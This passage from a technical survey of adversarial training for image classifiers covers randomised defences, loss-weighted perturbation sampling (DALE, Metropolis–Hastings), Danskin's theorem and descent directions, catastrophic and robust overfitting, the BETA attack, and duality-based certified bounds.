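In their example, the data lie at three positions on a line. Half have label −1 and are at 0. The rest have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move each point by at most 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the clean data, and the adversary can make either one misclassify every point.

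Now suppose the defender picks one of the two by a coin toss that the adversary can't see. The adversary has to move each point at 0 to one side or the other, which fools only one of the classifiers, so the expected error falls from 1 to 3/4. If the adversary always moved these points to the right, the defender could stick with the left-hand classifier and cut the error to 1/2. By tossing a coin of its own, the adversary prevents this. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, which is a mixed Nash equilibrium. (It is an equilibrium only between these two classifiers. One that always answered −1 would have an error of 1/2 whatever the adversary did.)

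Meunier and colleagues prove that when both the classifier and the adversary may randomise, the value of the game is the same whichever commits first, provided the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. If the classifier is deterministic, a gap can remain. This duality swaps the order of the classifier and the adversary, whereas the semi-infinite duality keeps the classifier fixed and swaps only t and λ.

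*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) showed that when the adversary is penalised for its perturbations, the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, and a suitable mixture of classifiers beats any single one. Good mixtures are harder to find. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), earlier methods restrict the players to particular families of distributions or to finitely many strategies, and general algorithms for continuous games are impractical or infeasible for this one. DALE randomises only the perturbation δ and trains one deterministic network, so these equilibrium results do not justify it.

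### From the density to a sampler

To train on the density, one must draw perturbations from it. Z is an integral over all of Δ and nobody can compute it for an image, but Langevin Monte Carlo doesn't need it. The method climbs the gradient of the log density while adding random noise ξ:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\log\lambda(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi$$

After many small steps, the positions it visits are distributed approximately according to λ. At threshold zero, log λ(δ) = log ℓ(δ) − log Z. Since log Z is constant in δ, its gradient is zero.

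Robey and colleagues use a variant from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives δ a momentum p and moves it as a physical particle would move. The velocity is the derivative of the kinetic energy with respect to p. If the momentum is Gaussian, the kinetic energy is quadratic and the result is the step above. If it has a Laplace distribution, the kinetic energy is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of p's coordinates, and the velocity is the sign of p. Each step therefore draws a random momentum, adds the gradient of the log density, and moves every coordinate by the same amount:

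$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big]$$

The temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 0, the noise disappears and only the sign of ∇log ℓ is left. This is the sign of the ordinary gradient ∇ℓ, because ∇log ℓ = ∇ℓ/ℓ and ℓ is positive, so the update is exactly the PGD step.

DALE departs from the theory in several ways:

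- The threshold is zero, because the right threshold for each example is unknown and a density that vanishes over whole regions is hard to sample from.
- There is no acceptance step. Exact samplers reject some moves to correct for the finite step size, and DALE keeps them all.
- The sampler normally runs for only ten steps, far too few to explore thousands of dimensions.
- The noise is tiny. The coefficient √(2ηT) is 10⁻³ on MNIST and 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10.

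A threshold of zero sounds like a mild simplification, and in one dimension it is, giving 4/3 instead of 2. In high dimensions it is severe. When the density is proportional to the loss, the expected loss is

$$\text{mean}+\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}$$

where both quantities describe the loss under uniform noise. Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, let each coordinate of δ range over [−1, 1], and let the loss be 1 plus the average coordinate of δ. The maximum is still 2. But the average of so many independent coordinates hardly varies, and the expected loss is about 1.0001. An exact sampler would be almost indistinguishable from random noise. A real network's loss is not this simple, but the formula holds for any positive loss, so sampling exactly at threshold zero is worthwhile only where random noise already makes the loss vary a lot.

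DALE avoids this problem because it doesn't sample exactly. In ordinary Langevin sampling, lowering the temperature to T raises the target density to the power 1/T, which sharpens it. In the one-dimensional case, a power of 10 gives an expected loss of 1.83 and a power of 100 gives 1.98. Small noise therefore raises the expected loss, as a high threshold would have.

At 10⁻⁴, very little of the randomness is left. The noise can reverse a coordinate's step only where the gradient of log ℓ is of roughly that size or smaller. Even if all 3,072 coordinates had gradients of 10⁻⁴, moving each one by the full 8/255 would change the loss by only about 1%. (The algorithm listing in the paper omits the sign and adds the noise directly to δ. The noise is then about an eightieth of a typical PGD step of 2/255.)

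### What the sampler itself contributes

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of sampling steps and compared each with a network trained using the same number of PGD steps. "Robust" is the percentage accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255.

| Steps in training | PGD, clean | PGD, robust | DALE, clean | DALE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
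| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

Training with three-step DALE produces a more robust network than training with twenty-step PGD, and takes less computation. But the experiment changes several things at once. DALE's search maximises the KL divergence between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, as TRADES does, whereas the PGD runs maximise the usual cross-entropy loss. DALE also has a clean-loss term whose weight ν adapts during training.

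The table suggests that these other differences matter more than the sampling. The gap is widest at one step, where DALE's update is almost noiseless. As the number of steps grows, robust accuracy mostly rises and clean accuracy falls, as with PGD. A chain converging to a density proportional to the loss would show the opposite trend in high dimensions, because its perturbations would drift back towards random noise.

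Robey and colleagues' sweep over noise coefficients from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ supports the same conclusion, since robustness began to degrade above 10⁻⁴. They also show that DALE's perturbations on MNIST are spread differently from PGD's. When projected onto the two directions in which the images vary most, DALE's perturbations vary less along the second. However, the change of loss could also explain this difference. A cleaner test would keep the KL loss and the multiplier fixed and only switch the noise on and off. On present evidence, DALE's inner loop is best understood as PGD with a different loss and a little noise.

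### Sampling where there are few dimensions

The density is more useful when the adversary chooses only a few numbers. In *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022) apply it to image transformations such as rotations and translations. They minimise the clean loss subject to a limit on the expected loss under the density, so the transformed images appear only in the constraint.

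They sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from a random transformation g and computes the loss. It then proposes another random transformation g′ and moves there with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\ell(g')}{\ell(g)}\Big)$$

The algorithm always accepts a proposed perturbation with a higher loss and sometimes accepts one with a lower loss. The normalizing constant Z cancels in the acceptance ratio. The algorithm needs no gradients, so it also works for transformations that aren't differentiable. Hounie and colleagues take only two steps. In the one-dimensional example, two such steps from a uniform start raise the expected loss from 1 to about 1.29, close to the 1.33 of the exact density.

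Hounie and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothed density does not fully capture the worst case. A network that meets their constraint can therefore still exceed the limit on the worst transformation. This matters less for their purposes than it would for security, because they want approximate invariance and better accuracy on ordinary test images.

Their ablation isolates the effect of the density better than DALE's. They kept the constraint and its multiplier and replaced only the sampling with uniform draws. At the same constraint levels, sampling by loss gave lower test error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The gap was large at the levels where the multiplier for uniform draws fell to nearly zero. At those levels, the uniform transformations were too easy to violate the constraint, while those drawn by loss were still hard enough for the constraint to affect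 training. The gains over earlier augmentation methods are modest. With a wide set of transformations, a small network reached 81.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.9% for TrivialAugment. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the new method did slightly worse.

Moro and Chamon apply the density to differential equations, where a network has to satisfy an equation at every point in space and time. They treat each point as a perturbation, and the loss is the squared amount by which the network violates the equation there. Training usually checks the equation at uniformly random points, but Moro and Chamon draw points by Metropolis–Hastings at threshold zero, discard the first 4,000 steps and keep 1,000 points. They avoid Langevin sampling because the loss already contains derivatives of the network, and its gradient would need higher-order ones. The table gives the average relative error, in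 per cent, for their method, for uniform points and for R3, a heuristic that also favours points with large violations.

| Equation | Uniform points | R3 | Sampling by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 30 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Convection, speed 50 | 56.5 | 29.0 | 3.74 |
| Reaction–diffusion, reaction rate 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.82 |
| Reaction–diffusion, reaction rate 5 | 79.6 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
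| Eikonal | 87.1 | 85.5 | 9.95 |

Sampling by loss helps most where uniform sampling fails, but it does slightly worse than R3 on both reaction–diffusion problems. Part of the gain may come from the multiplier, which adapts the balance between the equation and its boundary conditions, while the other two methods use fixed weights. The method takes about five times as much computation for a single equation. For a family of convection equations, however, uniform training needed six times as many evaluations of the equation per epoch to reach the same error. Thresholds above zero would bring the samples closer to the worst case, but Moro and Chamon leave them to future work.

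## How an inexact search for perturbations destabilises training

PGD training, perceptual training and DALE all end the search for δ with one perturbation per image, then update the weights using only that perturbation. An inexact search can make this update useless or even cause training to collapse. Even an exact search does not make the update safe, because several perturbations may be equally bad.

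### Why gradient ascent misses the worst perturbation

The loss is not concave in δ, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find its maximum. This is already true of a linear classifier with several classes, whose cross-entropy loss is convex in δ. A convex function reaches its maximum on the boundary of Δ, where it can have several local maxima. Hidden layers can add local maxima in the interior.

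For instance, two ReLUs can produce the loss max(0, δ) + 1.2 max(0, −δ) for δ between −1 and 1. This loss is 1 at δ = 1, 1.2 at δ = −1 and 0 at δ = 0. Ascent from any positive starting point stops at δ = 1 and misses the larger loss at δ = −1.

A poor δ also spoils the weight update. Suppose the loss is θδ² and θ = 1. The robust loss is 1, reached at δ = ±1, where the gradient with respect to θ is also 1, so a descent step on θ would lower the robust loss. But a search that starts at δ = 0 finds a zero gradient and does not move. The weight gradient at δ = 0 is also zero, so training stops with the robust loss unchanged. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the same point about networks in general, that a suboptimal δ can give the weights a useless update direction or none. Random starting points avoid this problem but not the lower peak in the ReLU example.

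*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, and relies on the good results of adversarial training in practice. As a partial defence, Mądry and colleagues argued that if PGD finds the worst perturbation within some smaller region, the weight step makes progress against an adversary restricted to that region. Their argument depends on a corollary of Danskin's theorem that turned out to be false.

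### What Danskin's theorem gives

Write φ(θ) for the robust loss on one example, and Δ*(θ) for the set of all perturbations that attain it. If Δ is closed and bounded and the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction d:

$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta^\star(\theta)} \big\langle d,\ \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big\rangle$$

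When a single perturbation attains the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. When several perturbations attain it, the change in φ depends on all of them, because the loss that rises fastest as the parameters change becomes the new maximum.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that the negative gradient at any exact maximiser is a descent direction for φ, provided it isn't zero. They showed that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference works for smooth functions but can fail at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Cevher's *Mathematics of Data* (2023) gives a very simple one, in which φ(θ) is the maximum of θδ over δ from −1 to 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains the maximum.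 Choosing δ = 1 gives a non-zero gradient, yet |θ| rises in both directions.

### Two equally bad perturbations

Suppose two perturbations, A and B, both give the maximum loss of 5. The weight gradient is (1, 3) at A and (1, −3) at B. If the search finds only A, training moves the weights along −(1, 3). The loss at A then changes at a rate of −(1 + 9) = −10, but the loss at B changes at −(1 − 9) = +8. By Danskin's formula, the robust loss rises at the larger of these two rates, 8. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but doesn't prevent it.

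Moving along (−1, 0) lowers both losses at a rate of 1. Its negative, (1, 0), is the average of the two gradients and the shortest vector on the line segment between them. In general, the direction of steepest descent is the negative of the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the maximisers' gradients.

The table continues the example with a step size of 0.1, assuming both losses change linearly. The single-gradient method uses the gradient at the worse perturbation, and picks A when the two are tied.

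| Steps taken | Loss at A | Loss at B | Robust loss, single gradient | Robust loss, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Like other subgradient methods, the single-gradient method zigzags, but after every second step it has made as much progress as the averaged gradient. If the loss is convex in θ, the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of φ, and *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) describes the set of subgradients as the weighted averages of the gradients at all maximisers. A subgradient method can raise the loss on some steps and still converge if the step size shrinks. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, so this explains why training might tolerate the error but doesn't guarantee that it will.

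The same problem can arise without an exact tie. If the loss at B starts at 4.5, A is the only maximiser and a small enough step lowers the robust loss, but a step of 0.1 raises the loss at B to 5.3. Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that searches from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues also found tightly clustered losses when they restarted PGD, which makes a unique worst perturbation less likely.

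### Averaging the gradients

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which collects several adversarial perturbations for the current weights, computes the weight gradient at each, and looks for the weighted average of these gradients that gives the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which describes DDi for language tasks, points out that the true set of maximisers may be infinite, so a finite sample only approximates the best direction. Each additional perturbation also requires another search and another weight gradient.

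On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages, and more stably, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales activations). PGD training still did better on the usual kind of network, which has ReLUs and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher adds in a lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The corollary is false, but this evidence suggests that its failure is not a major cause of poor robustness in ordinary networks.

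Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues found in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training produces larger and more variable weight gradients than ordinary training. The convergence of momentum SGD, the usual optimiser, depends heavily on that variance, so their optimiser limits how much each example contributes to the batch gradient.

### When the zigzag doesn't die out

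Even with an exact search, constant step sizes can keep the robust loss from settling. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study linear logistic regression, where the worst ℓ∞ perturbation has a closed form. With weights w and radius ε, the robust loss on one example is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. At that point, no allowed change to the matching input coordinate affects the loss. If the coordinate's value is smaller than ε, a robust classifier should give it zero weight. Gradient steps push the weight towards zero from either side, so with a constant step size it keeps jumping across zero.

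One such weight does little harm, but Feng and Paudice construct a single training example with one useful coordinate and an enormous number of tiny ones, whose combined oscillations outweigh the progress on the useful coordinate. They prove that for any radius below 2 and any sufficiently long training time T, there is a dataset on which the robust loss at step T is above a fixed constant, whatever constant step size is used. If training never stops, the loss rises infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually decreases at every step.

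The construction is extreme because it needs 16T⁴ tiny coordinates. At a radius of 1, the smallest T that the theorem covers is 65, which requires about 286 million coordinates. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss still converges to zero at a rate of roughly 1/t after t steps. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all datasets at once, but it doesn't imply failure on a typical one.

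Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In ordinary full-batch training with step size η, sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. In four kinds of network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, it rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. Random perturbations of the images did not have this effect in the one network where they were tested. Adversarial training thus seems to move towards flatter regions. However, this measure holds each perturbation fixed, so it misses the kinks in the loss where a different perturbation becomes the worst.

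### What theory guarantees

Gradient descent on a smooth loss finds an approximately stationary point in a reasonable number of steps, even if the loss is non-convex. Constrained min-max problems are harder. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021), Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete when the objective is non-convex in one variable and non-concave in the other. PPAD-complete problems, which include computing Nash equilibria, always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm for them is known. They also proved that any method that uses only the objective's values and gradients can need exponentially many queries.

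*On the Role of Constraints in the Complexity of Min-Max Optimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) later gave a simpler proof that covers polynomials of degree two. Both hardness proofs use constraints under which one player's choice limits the other's. In robust training, Δ doesn't depend on θ, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. But they do rule out an efficient general-purpose method for constrained min-max problems, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

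Positive results need more structure:

- If the adversary's objective is strongly concave in δ, as with the large penalty of Sinha and colleagues, the worst perturbation is unique and Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient.
- If the objective is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, descent-ascent with suitable step sizes converges to the single solution. Neural networks satisfy neither condition.
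- If the objective is merely convex in θ and concave in δ, plain descent-ascent can circle the solution, but averaging its iterates, with suitable step sizes, gives convergence.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game in which each player in turn picks the best reply to the other's last move. It proves that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier on a simple model of robust and non-robust features, although the game has a unique equilibrium in deterministic strategies and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. A multiplier on clean loss adds another source of oscillation, even when the search for δ is exact.

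### Catastrophic overfitting

The most severe failure occurs with the search that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Training with FGSM is several times faster than with PGD, but robustness to stronger attacks can vanish within a few epochs. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues had already seen one-step training fail this way at large ε.

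*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey et al., 2023) reports an example of this instability in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, at the usual radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD was 42.6% at its best checkpoint and 1.5% at the end of training. Its final accuracy under FGSM was 94.2%, well above its 75.4% on clean images.

FGSM computes each perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A network that learns to use this information may classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen. Training may also distort the loss surface so that the full-size FGSM step is harmless while shorter steps still cause errors. In both cases the training loss is low, and a constraint on robust loss measured with FGSM would appear to hold.

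*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to particular images. The researchers sorted each batch of 128 images into four groups by the network's confidence in the true class, then doubled the perturbation radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they did this to high-confidence images, but a collapse became more likely when they did it to low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified. With 32 groups of four images, a radius of 12/255 for a low-confidence group could still trigger a collapse. Halving the radius to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47.

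Their method therefore sets the radius for each image between 4/255 and 12/255, according to confidence, and softens the training labels. It uses one-step attacks but did not collapse, as its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 60.4% at the best checkpoint and 59.7% at the end. Those figures probably overstate its robustness, because AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, gave accuracies five or more points below those under PGD for several other methods that Zhao and colleagues tested.

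The experiment is good evidence that a uniform radius is a poor choice for one-step training. It also casts some doubt on the aim of minimising the worst-case loss over a fixed Δ, since training did better when the objective required less robustness on the hardest images.

### Robust overfitting

Training with multi-step attacks usually avoids this collapse, but robustness on test images can still decline gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. Robustness on the training images keeps improving, so the model is failing to generalise, and a stronger search for perturbations on the training set won't necessarily fix this.

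Robey, Pappas and colleagues reproduced the decline with ten-step PGD training, though its size depended on the attack used for testing. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points under 40-step PGD but by only 1.7 under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet the final network's accuracy was 42.6% under APGD and 39.5% under 40-step PGD. Accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so APGD must have missed some perturbations that fool the network.

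Stopping training early avoids most of the loss in robust accuracy. In their 2026 experiments, Zhao and colleagues ended training ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate. MART, a ten-step method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, lost 0.5 points of accuracy under ten-step PGD between its best and final checkpoints, compared with 8.0 in the 2023 experiments. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the short final phase is a likely reason for the smaller decline.

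### Should the adversary maximise a different loss?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the loss that the adversary maximises. The aim is to reduce classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training replaces it with a surrogate, usually cross-entropy. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the network limits the error by minimising it. But maximising cross-entropy is a poor strategy for the adversary, because raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the error.

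They illustrate this with a linear classifier for three classes. Given the input (x₁, x₂), it outputs the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁) and predicts the class with the highest score. The clean input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and perturbations can have a Euclidean norm of at most 0.8.

| Adversary maximises | δ | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Correct |
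| Margin of a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The adversary that maximises cross-entropy finds the exact maximum but still doesn't fool the classifier, even though a successful perturbation exists. Raising the scores of both wrong classes a little increases cross-entropy, but misclassification requires only one of those scores to exceed the correct class's score.

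Their alternative gives the players different objectives. The adversary maximises the largest margin, meaning the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one:

$$\delta^\star\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

The network then minimises cross-entropy at x + δ*. If the largest margin is positive, δ* causes a misclassification, and if it is negative, no perturbation in Δ does. The game is no longer zero-sum because the adversary maximises the margin while the network minimises cross-entropy. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation depends on the solution of another.

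The algorithm, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, ten-step BETA takes about 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. A variant proposed in an appendix trains on the perturbations for all wrong classes, giving more weight to those with larger margins. In the linear example, (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.57, 0.57) are tied, so this variant would weight them equally, much as DDi averages gradients.

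Robey, Pappas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with each method. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best and last checkpoints.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 45.9 / 39.5 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 / 81.4 | 47.8 / 42.9 | 43.3 / 41.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.2 / 45.0 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
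| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 49.2 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

BETA training almost eliminates the late decline. At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA has 1.7 points higher clean accuracy than ten-step PGD but is no more robust. PGD takes far less computation, and choosing its best checkpoint only requires a validation set.

BETA is more convincing as an attack for testing. With 30 steps and no restarts, it estimated the accuracy of nine leading models to within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's figures and took about a fifth of the time. An existing targeted version of APGD did equally well or slightly better on all nine, so targeting individual wrong classes may matter more than the choice of optimiser.

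### In defence of the zero-sum form

Cross-entropy bounds the error at every perturbation, so the largest cross-entropy over Δ bounds the worst-case error. When a network misclassifies an image, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the robust loss on an image is below 0.69, no perturbation in Δ can make the network misclassify it. In the linear example the robust loss is 0.97, so the bound correctly gives no assurance. Robey, Pappas and colleagues' conclusion that the surrogate voids all guarantees on robustness is therefore too strong, although the cross-entropy maximiser does fail as a test of whether a misclassification exists.

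The two-objective form gives a tighter bound (0.92 in the example), but the bound from the zero-sum form is also valid. With only two classes, cross-entropy increases with the margin, so both adversaries choose the same perturbation and the two forms coincide.

The zero-sum form also has a simpler gradient. When the adversary maximises something other than the network's loss, the full gradient has an extra term for the adversary's response, as in strategic classification. BETA's training algorithm holds the perturbation it has found fixed when taking the gradient, so its updates may not follow the gradient of its objective.

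The missing term is difficult to compute because, as Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level*, the standard formula requires the inner problem to have a unique solution, which non-convex problems generally lack. They replace the inner search with a finite grid of candidates and a small penalty that spreads weight over the best ones, which makes the inner problem's optimal value differentiable. Halving the grid's part of their error bound in m dimensions requires 2^m times as many candidates, which is practical for a handful of dimensions but impossible for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

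Both guarantees also assume an exact search. PGD can stop at a perturbation with a loss of 0.5 when another in Δ has a loss of 2, and BETA can return a negative margin when a positive one exists. A valid bound on the error requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, but any perturbation found by ascent gives only a lower bound.

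## Training on guaranteed bounds obtained from duality

Minimising the lower bound found by searching for perturbations is risky. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that this objective is too low wherever the search does badly, which can draw training towards those weights. An upper bound is safer because the objective is too high where the bound is loose, so training tends to move away from those weights. Lagrangian duality gives upper bounds that training can minimise directly. Unlike the Wasserstein certificate, these bounds hold for each image separately.

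### A multiplier for every layer equation

Take one image x and one wrong class. Write z₀ for the perturbed image and z_{k+1} = h_k(z_k) for the output of layer k. Choose the vector c so that cᵀz_K is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The adversary's problem is then

$$\max_{z_0,\dots,z_K}\; c^\top z_K\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_0-x\in\Delta,\;\; z_{k+1}=h_k(z_k)$$

If the maximum is negative, no perturbation in Δ makes the network prefer that class. Solving this exactly is too hard, so Dvijotham and colleagues remove the layer equations as constraints and charge for violating them instead:

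$$B(\lambda)=\max_{z_0,\dots,z_K}\Big[c^\top z_K+\sum_k \lambda_k^\top\big(h_k(z_k)-z_{k+1}\big)\Big]$$

Each z_k now varies freely within a box that contains every value the real layer can take. Each layer has its own vector of multipliers λ_k, whose entries may be negative because the constraints are equations.

Any multipliers λ give a valid bound B(λ). When the worst perturbation passes through the real network, its activations satisfy every layer equation, so all the terms with multipliers vanish and the bracket equals the true maximum. These activations are among the candidates in the maximisation, so B(λ) is at least the true maximum, although poor multipliers make it loose.

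The bound also takes little computation. The bracket is a sum of terms that each involve a single z_k, so the maximisation splits into one small problem per layer, with a closed-form solution for linear layers and ReLUs. The boxes come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with the range of each pixel and computes the smallest and largest value of every unit, layer by layer, as if the unit's inputs varied independently.

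The training loss is cross-entropy with the true score differences replaced by the bounds B, one for each wrong class. Cross-entropy increases with each difference, so this loss is an upper bound on the robust loss. Training minimizes the upper bound over the weights and the multipliers, and a single gradient step can update both. An image has a certificate if B is negative for every wrong class, and the certified error is the share of test images without one.

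### A safe network that the bound cannot certify

Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and a network computes

$$f=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)-x_1$$

This always equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so its true maximum is 1. Now treat a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ as free variables between −2 and 2, and give both equations the same multiplier λ. The bound is

$$\max_a\,[\mathrm{relu}(a)-\lambda a]+\max_b\,[\mathrm{relu}(b)-\lambda b]+\max_{x_1}\,(2\lambda-1)x_1$$

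| λ | Term in a | Term in b | Term in x₁ | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Setting λ = 0 gives the IBP bound. The best bound is 2, and using different multipliers for the two equations doesn't improve it.

Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 1.5 − f. The margin never falls below 0.5, so the network is safe. But the bound f ≤ 2 guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.5, so no choice of multipliers can certify the network.

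The relaxation is loose because it allows a and b to both be ±2, although |a| + |b| is at most 2 for any actual input. Splitting the problem into cases makes the bound exact. Once the signs of a and b are fixed, both ReLUs are linear, and f equals x₁, x₂, −x₂ or −x₁, none of which exceeds 1. Fixing only the sign of a leaves the bound at 2. Exact verifiers use this kind of splitting, called branch and bound, but n uncertain ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases, which is far too slow to do at every training step.

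### Multipliers from a backward pass

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from a geometric relaxation. If the input ẑ of a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0, they allow its output z to be anywhere in a triangle:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-l)}{u-l}$$

ReLUs whose input cannot change sign stay exact. The relaxed network's possible final scores form a convex set that contains every score the real network can produce, so the adversary's problem becomes a linear programme.

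Solving a linear programme for every image and class would take too long. But its dual has the form of a network almost identical to backpropagation, so valid multipliers take one backward pass:

1. Start at the output with the vector c.
2. Multiply by the transposed weights of the layer, as in ordinary backpropagation.
3. At each ReLU, multiply by 0 if it is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − l) if it is uncertain.
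4. Continue to the input, then compute the bound from the values collected on the way.

The dual leaves a free number between 0 and 1 at each uncertain ReLU. Every choice gives a valid bound, so Wong and Kolter set the number to u/(u − l) instead of optimising it. In the example, u = 2 and l = −2, so this gives ½, the best multiplier in the table.

Most of the computation goes into finding l and u. Wong and Kolter apply the same dual bound to every unit, layer by layer, and the resulting ranges are much tighter than those from IBP. For one random network, the true range of an output was 1.81 to 1.85. Their bound gave almost the same range, while IBP gave −11.68 to 13.47. But the method needs a pass for every input coordinate and for every uncertain ReLU. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST took about five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Wong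 and Kolter judged the method infeasible for ImageNet. Some runs failed to converge at a radius of 0.1 unless the radius started at 0.05 and grew during training.

### One set of multipliers for the whole dataset

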